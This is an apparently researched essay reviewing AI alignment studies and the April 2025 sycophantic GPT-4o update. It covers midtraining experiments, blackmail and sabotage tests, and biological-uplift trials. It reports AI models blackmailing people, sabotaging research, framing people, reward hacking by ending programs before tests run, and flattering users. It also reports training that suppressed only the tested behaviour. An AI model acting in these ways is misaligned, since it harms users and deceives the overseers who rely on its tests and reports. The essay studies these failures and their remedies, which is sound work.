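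They concluded that the third explanation was largely right. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training had affected the Claude character rather than the underlying model. Better safety data reduced the misbehaviour, as did adding fictional stories about admirable AI systems before chat training, with nothing else changed. Misbehaviour also fell during reinforcement learning, whereas it should have risen under the first two explanations.

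The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker than it looks because Anthropic used only environments that target harmlessness. The experiment therefore could not show whether training in other skills, such as coding, makes blackmail more likely. The success of the remedies does not show what caused the blackmail either, since a remedy can work without addressing the cause. To test whether science fiction had taught Claude to blackmail people, Anthropic would have to train a model without the science fiction.

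The experiments on remedies are more convincing. The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 generated examples in which an AI faced a temptation much like those in the tests and did not give in. The tests covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then produced new examples with an instruction encouraging the AI to think about its values, which they removed before training. In these examples the AI explained why it would not cheat, whereas in the earlier ones it had often just done its work. Training on the new examples lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on a set nearly three times as large (85 million tokens) lowered it to about 1%.

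A set of three million tokens did as well as the 85 million tokens in which the AI resisted temptation. In the smaller set, the AI advised a user who faced a dilemma. In one example, a security engineer at a power company asks how much of the grid a program should be able to shut off without human approval. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Claude had drafted each answer and then rewritten it to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate rose to 19%.

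In a separate experiment, the researchers took a model fresh from pretraining and trained it on stories about AI systems that behaved well and documents that discussed the constitution. After ordinary chat training, the model blackmailed people in 19% of tests, compared with 65% for the same model without this material. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, and larger collections of documents produced bigger improvements, up to the largest tested (350 million tokens).

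The most useful failure concerned the tests. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on imitations of the blackmail scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike those scenarios it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that had not been trained on the imitations. The training had mostly removed the behavior Anthropic was using to detect the problem, so a developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have concluded that Sonnet 4.5 was safe.

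### Why the three studies disagree

The studies differ in so many ways that their headline results are hard to compare.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, or the models underlying them |
| Documents | AI systems in situations like the test questions | The same collection | Discussions of Claude's constitution, and stories |
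| Amount | 5.5 billion tokens, or 0.5 billion near the end | 0.34 billion tokens | Up to 0.35 billion tokens |
| Later training | Chat training with some safety examples | Reasoning problems, no safety training | Chat training, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness |
| Main tests | Two-option questions | The same questions, chats and agent tasks | Blackmail and other temptations |
| Tried documents about bad AI? | Yes | Yes | No |

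OpenAI's results conflict less with those of Tice and colleagues than they first seem to. OpenAI found the same pattern when it used the same questions, but the pattern vanished on realistic tests. Tice and colleagues never ran those tests, and their models were too small for most tests of that kind. The two results are consistent if the documents mainly taught the models how to answer questions that resembled the documents.

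The contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic is harder to explain. The amount of text is probably not the reason, since both companies used at most around 350 million tokens. The contrast comes partly from the tests. Both companies used versions of the same blackmail scenario, and on that test OpenAI also found that documents about good AI beat documents about bad AI. If OpenAI had published only its blackmail result, people would have read it as support for Anthropic's finding.

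The content of the documents may explain more. The documents OpenAI used describe many fictional AI systems, each making one choice. Anthropic's describe a single character in detail, give it the name the model will later use, and explain why it acts as it does. The difference in content might also explain why fiction worked for Anthropic after failing for Tice and colleagues. The AI was often a minor character in the rewritten novels, whereas some of Anthropic's stories narrated how the AI reached its decisions. Anthropic's models were also far more capable, so they may have learned things from a story that a small model would miss.

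Later training is the other likely reason. Anthropic followed its documents with training that encouraged the same behavior, while OpenAI followed its documents with unrelated training, which may have erased their effect.

None of this shows that stories about bad AI are harmless. Anthropic did not train any model on them, so its study shows only that good documents help. If OpenAI's researchers are right that any discussion of AI safety helps, training on documents about villains might have produced part of the same improvement.

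### Closer tests

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) helps to decide between these explanations. The researchers used models of up to 110 billion parameters and up to a billion tokens of midtraining. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about clerks who always hire the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned every model on 8,192 assignments in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted both motives equally well.

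When the two motives conflicted, the models' choices matched the documents they had been trained on. Versions of the largest model trained on documents about the charter chose the fair crew 90% of the time, and versions trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The researchers then changed 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) to favour the opposite motive. Fair choices fell from 90% to 13%, and cheapest choices fell from 92% to 46%. The model that had stopped following the charter could still recite it and endorsed it about as readily as before.

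Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In another model, the charter documents made fair choices 34% more common after ordinary fine-tuning but only 8% more common after one form of reinforcement learning, even though none of the training examples contradicted the charter. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter but still picked the cheapest crew.

These results favour later training as the explanation. Documents seem to determine how a model behaves where later training leaves this open, but a little contrary evidence can outweigh them. This would explain both why Anthropic's improvement lasted and why OpenAI's faded. Baines and colleagues ran most of their conditions only once, and the behaviour they studied in clerks is very different from blackmail. They also point out that the large developers probably have better methods than the published ones.

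A model that learns to cheat in reinforcement learning, for instance by ending a program before the tests can run, can become broadly misaligned, as models did after training on insecure code. Other researchers had found an effective remedy called inoculation prompting. They told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, and it then cheated without becoming misaligned in other ways. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether giving a model documents beforehand could have the same effect. They gave a 70-billion-parameter model 56,000 documents describing such cheating as a useful way to find flaws, and then trained it on coding problems that it could solve only by cheating.

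Judging by its own statements, the model accepted the idea, since it spoke well of this kind of cheating and defended it in debate. But once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not been given the documents. The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where higher is worse, and the five runs without scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the chance of all four scoring above all five would be 1 in 126. The prompting remedy did work in the same set-up, so it was possible to reduce misalignment there.

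As a check, Jose and Stastny also wrote documents linking cheating to particular ethical opinions previously unconnected with it, and models that learned to cheat adopted those opinions. So documents could create a new association, even though they had failed to break the existing one between cheating and being bad. If stories about treacherous machines have already given models such associations, a developer may find it hard to remove them by writing new documents.

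Two of the groups that had disagreed also worked together. Tice and Tomek Korbak, who led OpenAI's study, co-wrote *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026). The team invented a word for a special setting in which an AI may misbehave, taught it to models through documents, and then placed all the harmful training examples in that setting. In a model with 120 billion parameters, this cut misbehaviour outside the setting from 41% to 17% on tests unlike the harmful examples. The result did not hold reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and plain inoculation prompting worked better overall. The team reported all of these results in the paper's summary.

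An experiment that could settle the original disagreement would use one large model and vary only the documents it was trained on and whether later training included safety examples. The documents would be about bad AI, about good AI, a constitution with reasons, or unrelated text of the same length. Running each of the eight combinations three times would take 24 runs, and every model would take the same chat and agent tests. If the constitution helped even without safety examples, the content of Anthropic's documents would be the likely reason for the company's success, but if it helped only with those examples, the likely reason would be the later training. If models trained on documents about bad AI behaved better than those trained on unrelated text, that would support OpenAI's suggestion that any discussion of safety helps. Baines and colleagues come closest to this design, but none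 of their documents described AI villains.

### What changed in the training curriculum

Anthropic says its findings led to most of the changes it made to Claude's safety training data between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. Before reinforcement learning, Anthropic now trains the model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that follow it. It then uses examples that explain why an action is right, many of which show Claude advising somebody else. In reinforcement learning, Anthropic added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to plain chats. Claude never needed the tools to answer, and the users' requests stayed the same, but its behaviour in the temptation tests improved faster.

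Anthropic also now tries to keep the blackmail scenarios it uses as tests unlike anything in the training data, so that a better score indicates better behaviour elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 remain the only released models that it trained on imitations of those scenarios.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the blackmail tests. Anthropic had changed several parts of the curriculum at once and made routine improvements to data and rewards, so it is unclear from the score which change was responsible. The smaller experiments are better evidence of what each change did. Kutasov and colleagues say that a zero does not rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test, and that they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Jose and Stastny's result suggests that this caution is justified.

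The 164 examples that overturned the charter suggest that other developers may gain more from searching their fine-tuning data for a few contradictory cases than from writing another hundred million tokens of good ones. Deleting the worst parts of a bad dataset may not be enough. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes models trained on artificial records of AI agents at work. Another model had generated the records and had been told to include harmful actions. Removing those actions from the records did not remove the misalignment they caused. The researchers suspect that traces of the instructions remained throughout the data, perhaps in the agents' choice of tools or the order in which they used them, but they have not found out which.

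## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In those experiments, researchers chose what the models would learn from. A company can leave part of that choice to its customers by training a model on their approval, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

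### From release to withdrawal

Most of the dates below come from the second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Others come from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

- March: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Late in the month OpenAI released an update known internally as GG.
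- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI began releasing the next update, HH, and finished on Friday.
- Sunday 27 April: The company decided that HH was behaving unacceptably. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.
- Monday 28 April: OpenAI began putting GG back, which took about 24 hours.
- Tuesday 29 April: It published a short first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.
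- Friday 2 May: It published the longer second account.

One user jokingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also described more serious effects, saying the model had endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, at a time when many were asking it for deeply personal advice.

### How approval outweighed the other rewards

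OpenAI first fine-tunes a model on examples of ideal answers, then trains it with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each answer. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI weights each signal, and these weights help determine how the model behaves.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

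An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about the cereal café, and the model writes a frank answer and a flattering one. The primary signal scores them 0.8 and 0.6, while users' approval scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are

frank = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

| Weight on approval (invented) | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
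|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer overtakes the frank one once w passes one third, even though each signal still gives both answers the same scores as before. Suppose two teams each propose a change that adds 0.2 to the weight on approval. The frank answer scores higher when each change is tested alone, but the flattering answer scores higher when the two are combined. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and it said that each of the April changes had looked beneficial individually. Even a small lead is enough to make the model favour flattery, because training keeps pushing it towards whichever answer scores higher, as happened with the simulated car that never swerved left.

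OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested the explanation directly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that teams that examined HH concluded its training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

The thumbs signal is unlikely to be the whole cause. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which would include GG, released before OpenAI added the signal. Research on open models also points to earlier stages of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured three families of models at successive stages and found that two habits, validating the user and avoiding direct answers, increased sharply during fine-tuning on example answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language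 Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of models from five lineages. It found that the tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent after pretraining but present in every version that had gone through later training. Removing the thumbs signal alone would probably still leave a model somewhat sycophantic.

### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before a launch. It scored the model on fixed sets of prompts, which it calls offline evaluations. It ran safety tests, which focused mostly on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. It had experts talk to the model, in what staff called "vibe checks". It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users.

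The offline evaluations and A/B tests generally looked good. Four employees told the Times that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Some of the experts thought the model felt slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's rules for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI relied on the test results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

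Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be literally true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but OpenAI's version makes the testers' concerns seem vaguer than they apparently were.

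The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked, because it measured much the same thing that the new training signal rewarded. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery should do well on a test of approval. Delphi's developers had a similar problem when they tested the model with workers from the same marketplace that had supplied its training judgements.

Suppose OpenAI had put the chance of a serious fault at 30% because of its experts' unease. If a faulty model and a sound one would each pass the user trial nine times out of ten, a pass should leave that estimate unchanged. If users enjoy flattery enough that the faulty model is more likely to pass, a pass should raise it. The offline scores had a different weakness, since a test of mathematics or coding can hardly detect flattery. Neither the user trial nor the offline scores gave OpenAI much reason to dismiss what its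 experts had noticed.

This case doesn't show that a company should cancel a launch whenever a tester feels uneasy. Outsiders heard about this hunch because it was right, and OpenAI has not published how many earlier updates felt off to its experts and turned out fine. But OpenAI could have tested for the problem before deciding whether to launch. The complaint, as the Times describes it, was that HH used over-the-top praise and was too eager to keep a conversation going. That is specific enough to test, and testing would probably have delayed the launch only briefly.

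### What OpenAI promised and what it did

Across the two accounts, OpenAI said it would

- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B tests looked good;
- add sycophancy tests to its launch process, improve its other evaluations and A/B tests, and give more weight to hands-on testing;
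- let volunteers try some updates before launch;
- change its training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, and count long-term satisfaction more heavily than immediate reactions;
- let users choose among several personalities;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The clearest sign of change came in August 2025, when OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for its next main model, included a section on sycophancy. OpenAI had scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores in training to reduce the model's reward for flattery. In October it published further tests after working with more than 170 mental health experts. The Times reported that by the end of November users could choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly".

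OpenAI's later *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover emotional reliance on the chatbot in long simulated conversations, but their sections on safety, health and factual errors give no score for sycophancy. OpenAI may still run the test internally, but outsiders cannot use those sections to track the 2025 figure across later models.

OpenAI now lets some behavioural tests block a model. GPT-6 Astra had to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use it widely. OpenAI introduced these evaluations because of the model's hacking abilities and a security incident, so they are weak evidence that the company would stop a launch over an irritating personality.

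The promise about long-term satisfaction is the most doubtful. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. People may return daily because a product is useful, as OpenAI says, but users were also more likely to return daily to HH.

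### Whether flattery fell

By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than the latest GPT-4o. On prepared conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. But OpenAI does not say whether the grader used for the training reward also produced these results. If it did, GPT-5 may partly have learned forms of sycophancy that the grader misses.

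*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an independent audit, also found a drop in bad behaviour from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Research assistants pasted messages from a simulated user into the ordinary ChatGPT website for 20 turns at a time, starting from 14 opening messages involving conspiracy theories, mania and pseudoscience. The audit measured flattery, escalation, harmful advice and support for delusions, weighted by severity, and GPT-4o produced three times as much per turn as GPT-5. GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

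Kirgis and colleagues also found that such results may not last. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API, which most researchers use to test models, as it did on the website. When they tested the API again two months later, the behaviour had reversed completely. Their two human graders agreed only moderately, but switching between graders did not change the main findings.

The evidence after GPT-5 is less clear. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a simulated user put pressure on eight recent models over five messages. GPT-6 Astra gave in or flattered the user in 27.4% of 390 scenarios, and rates across the eight models ranged from 26.2% to 64.4%. The researchers had selected difficult scenarios, so the rate in ordinary use is presumably lower. They did not test GPT-4o or GPT-5, so their figures cannot show a trend.

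Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear change in sycophancy over time. That is some evidence against steady progress across the industry, but they compared only first replies. In the FIGS conversations, 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison could have missed models getting better at holding their position later in a conversation.

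Changing a model's instructions can reduce sycophancy quickly, and OpenAI tried this that Sunday night. When Pulipaka and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to prioritise accuracy, its sycophancy rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1%. But its failure rate on a separate set of scenarios about emotional support rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, mostly because it ignored or misdescribed what users had said about their feelings. A prompt that also asked for proportionate warmth reduced sycophancy to 8.2% without this increase, though the researchers had tuned the prompt on their own scoring rules.

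The evidence is mixed on how much users want flattery, which affects whether user approval will keep pushing models back towards it. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study in Science in which people consistently preferred sycophantic models to non-sycophantic ones. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. But their ordinary chatbot was already fairly sycophantic, so people may like some flattery but not a lot. That would fit the complaints about HH, though not its success in the A/B test.

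### The accounts as publications

OpenAI's first account blamed "short-term feedback" and listed some remedies. The programmer Simon Willison, writing in *30th April 2025*, called it "relatively thin". He was delighted with the second account, and in *2nd May 2025* he compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage. In it, OpenAI explained how it combined its reward signals and what it checked before a launch, and disclosed that it had overruled the doubts of its own experts. Other developers could use this to look for the same gap in their own tests. Critics could also check the list of promises, and in July Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) compared the company's statements with its actions.

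OpenAI left out nearly everything a researcher would need to verify the explanation. It gave no reward weights, training data or test scores, and did not say how many people took part in the A/B test or by how much they preferred the new version. It also published no sycophancy score for HH and measured GPT-5's improvement against a later GPT-4o, so nobody outside the company can tell how much worse HH was.

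OpenAI's most serious omission was not saying that GG, the version it restored, was one of the updates Altman had called too sycophantic. It told users that this version gave "more balanced" answers, which may have been true compared with HH. The Times reports that OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. The newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. These cases don't show how much any one version contributed. Still, someone who read only OpenAI's accounts would have thought the problem was over by the end of April.

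OpenAI probably would not have published either account if users had not complained. It admitted that it had expected the update to be subtle, had not announced it proactively and had put too little in the release notes. The emails in March had led to an internal inquiry but no public report. By 30 April several journalists had contacted Willison about the story, and OpenAI published the detailed account only after critics had called the first one inadequate. OpenAI does sometimes publish bad news without an outcry, as it did with its 2026 experiments on documents about good and bad AI, but those results did not reflect badly on a product that 500 million people were using each week.

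If OpenAI had listened to its testers and dropped HH before launch, users would have been better off, but other developers might never have learned that a thumbs-up button could help make a model worse.

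## Trials that found no added danger from AI

Most of the failures described so far disappointed the people who found them, but a developer testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon hopes for a null result (no statistically detectable difference). The developer therefore has little reason to hide such a result. The risk is that readers will take it as proof that the model is safe.

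The best test of added danger is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign people to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, then give both groups the same tasks. The difference in performance between the groups is the "uplift", the help the model gives beyond what people could find for themselves.

### Three trials

RAND, an American research institute, tested two models from the summer of 2023. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) compared 12 teams of three. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had a model. Each team had seven weeks to plan an attack, and experts scored the plan's viability from 1 to 9. Teams with a model averaged 3.30, and those without one 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this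 big 64% of the time. The experts rated no plan as satisfactory.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a trial in which 50 biology experts and 50 students each answered five questions in writing. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous requests. Average accuracy was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students. OpenAI judged that neither difference was statistically significant and that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

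Both trials measured what people could write down, but the non-profit Active Site tested what they could do in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The preregistered main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks, and the staff who assessed the work did not know who had used a model. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded, as did five of the 76 without.

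| | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Two unnamed models, summer 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 version | Leading models of June to August 2025 |
| Participants | 12 teams of three | 50 experts, 50 students | 153 novices |
| Main outcome | Viability of a written plan (1 to 9) | Accuracy of written answers (out of 10) | Completing three laboratory tasks |
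| Effect of having a model | −0.22 points | +0.88 (experts), +0.25 (students) | 5.2% succeeded, against 6.6%; ratio 0.79 |
| 95% interval | −1.2 to +0.8 (calculated below) | None in its summary of findings | Ratio of 0.24 to 2.62 |

### What the trials could not rule out

"No significant difference" means that the data are compatible with a true difference of zero. They are also compatible with other values, and a 95% confidence interval shows which ones. RAND's published figures are enough to calculate it. The difference was −0.22 and the t-statistic, which is the difference divided by its standard error, was −0.49. The standard error was therefore 0.22 / 0.49 ≈ 0.45. With so few teams, the interval extends about 2.24 standard errors in each direction:

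−0.22 ± 2.24 × 0.45 ≈ −1.2 to +0.8.

The models may have made the plans anywhere from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 would have raised the average score from about 3.5 to 4.3, still below 7, the lowest satisfactory score on RAND's scale. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that these models did not turn a typical team's bad plan into a workable one, but weak evidence against a smaller benefit.

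The trial also had little statistical power. The teams varied so much that it would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if that effect was at least about (2.24 + 0.88) × 0.45 ≈ 1.4 points, or 40% of the internet-only average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's members probably mattered much more than whether it had a model. They also acknowledged that unsuitable participants or flaws in the design could have produced a null result even if the models were dangerous.

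Active Site had many more participants, but its tasks proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. Only 6.6% succeeded without a model, so the power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (from 6.6% to about 12%) was roughly 36%. Raising it to 90% would have taken around 450 people per group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes among the people with models would have changed the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

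How much a null result proves also depends on the claim it is tested against. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the Active Site results. The median predictions were that 12% of people would succeed without models and 27% with them. If the true rate with models had been 27%, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 participants would have been about one in a million, so the trial refuted that prediction. But the same medians imply that models would multiply success by 27 / 12 = 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters were therefore badly wrong about how often novices succeed but may have been right about how much models help.

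Sixty-five of them answered again after learning the results. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which seems a sensible response to a weak null result.

Researchers who want to show that a model adds no serious danger need a different test, called equivalence testing. They have to decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, then show that all plausible effects are smaller. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend this method in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* for trials that find nothing significant. They also recommend 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern, such as a fivefold increase.

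The interval in Active Site's trial has an upper limit of 2.62, which is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make novices five times as likely to succeed under those conditions. The trial does not rule out a twofold increase, and researchers have not agreed on how large an increase should cause concern. OpenAI said in 2024 that setting this threshold was one of the hardest parts of the work.

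The trial also produced some signs of a benefit. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps when each step was compared separately. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks and estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. But they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so the estimate is better treated as a reason to run a larger trial than as a finding.

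### When nothing goes wrong in any test

Safety tests often produce no failures at all, and a simple calculation shows how much this proves. Suppose each test has a probability p of producing a harmful result. The chance that n independent tests produce none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that would still give a clean record 5% of the time, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

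p ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. Getting the limit down to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean tests. (The formula Navaie used for ten alignment papers gives slightly higher limits because it marks the top of a two-sided interval.)

RAND's trial shows how little a small number of tests can prove, even when none succeeds. Eleven teams had access to a model, including three outside the main comparison, and none wrote a satisfactory plan. The rule of three puts the upper limit on their success rate at 3/11, or 27%, but the rule is approximate for so few tests, and the exact limit is 24%. If 24% of such teams could write a satisfactory plan, 11 failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time.

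The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one request provide much less evidence than 300 independent tests. Attackers also look for requests that work and repeat them, rather than choosing requests at random.

### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

OpenAI compared the groups on five measures, for five tasks, among both experts and students, which makes 50 comparisons. If AI made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one significant result would be about 92%. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, in this case lowering it from 0.05 to 0.001. None of the differences met the corrected threshold. In a footnote, OpenAI said that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only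 total accuracy.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that the correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis. He argued that OpenAI had an obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, and needed only one test to answer it. Marcus thought the correction had turned a result that should count as significant into a null, probably by accident. He added that 25 people per group was too few and that failing to find an effect cannot prove there is none.

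The correction made real effects much harder to detect. A comparison of two groups of 25 that has 80% power at the usual threshold has only about 24% power at a threshold of 0.001. A correction that strict makes sense when a false alarm is the worse mistake, but OpenAI wrote in its own report that missing a real danger could be much worse.

There is also a good argument for correcting, since researchers could otherwise pick whichever of the 50 results looked best. Some of Marcus's other evidence has this weakness. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about 17% of the time. Marcus also noted that, on each of the five tasks, more experts reached the high score with GPT-4 than without it. He compared this to five coins all landing tails,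 which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so a few unusually able people in one group could have put that group ahead on every task.

OpenAI's report partly answers the criticism. In it, OpenAI warned readers not to rely on statistical significance alone, said that the trial could detect only very large effects, and concluded that GPT-4 might help experts find information about biological threats. Calling the result "null" therefore understates how close OpenAI's conclusion was to Marcus's view. OpenAI also had an unusual reason to keep the trial small, because each participant learns something about a dangerous subject, and adding participants to increase statistical power spreads more of that knowledge.

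The results suggest that GPT-4 may have helped experts somewhat, and they are poor evidence that it gave no help. One newsletter, however, ran the headline *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* and said the model was no riskier than online search. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which was preparing further tests with OpenAI, described the finding as a "mild uplift".

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest publishing both corrected and uncorrected p-values, with effect sizes and intervals, so that readers can judge for themselves. Researchers can avoid most of the argument over correction by naming one main outcome before they begin, as Active Site did. But they also need a pilot large enough to reveal whether that outcome is too rare to study, as Active Site's experience shows.

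### Newer models and newer results

A null result about language models can go out of date quickly because the models change, whereas one about a drug can hold for decades because the drug stays the same. Both of the early trials used models from mid-2023 and appeared in January 2024. Active Site's trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper came out on 18 February 2026. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to one of its senior authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. Participants could use two of these, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but only towards the end.

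A week before the trial started, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of o3, one of the models in the trial, to reach its high-risk category for biological weapons. The trial could therefore provide little evidence about the models that most worried OpenAI.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is less reassuring than the early trials. Vaccaro and colleagues list several trials by Anthropic, giving the average score with a model divided by the average without one. In May 2025 the ratio was 2.5 for Claude Opus 4 (significant) and 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 (not significant). In November, on a different task, it was 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.82 for Opus 4. Anthropic did not publish the number of participants or release the data, so outsiders cannot judge the positive results any better than they could judge a null result.

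Comparing studies by these ratios can mislead, though Vaccaro and colleagues say the ratios make such comparisons possible. They give OpenAI's 2024 trial a ratio of 1.15, yet on one task in that trial four times as many experts reached a high score with GPT-4 as without it. A ratio of average scores can differ greatly from a ratio of success rates for the same people. Anthropic's 2.5 and Active Site's 0.79 therefore do not measure the same thing.

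A computer-based trial published in the same month as Active Site's paper found a large effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. On one of the benchmarks, people with models did no better than people without.

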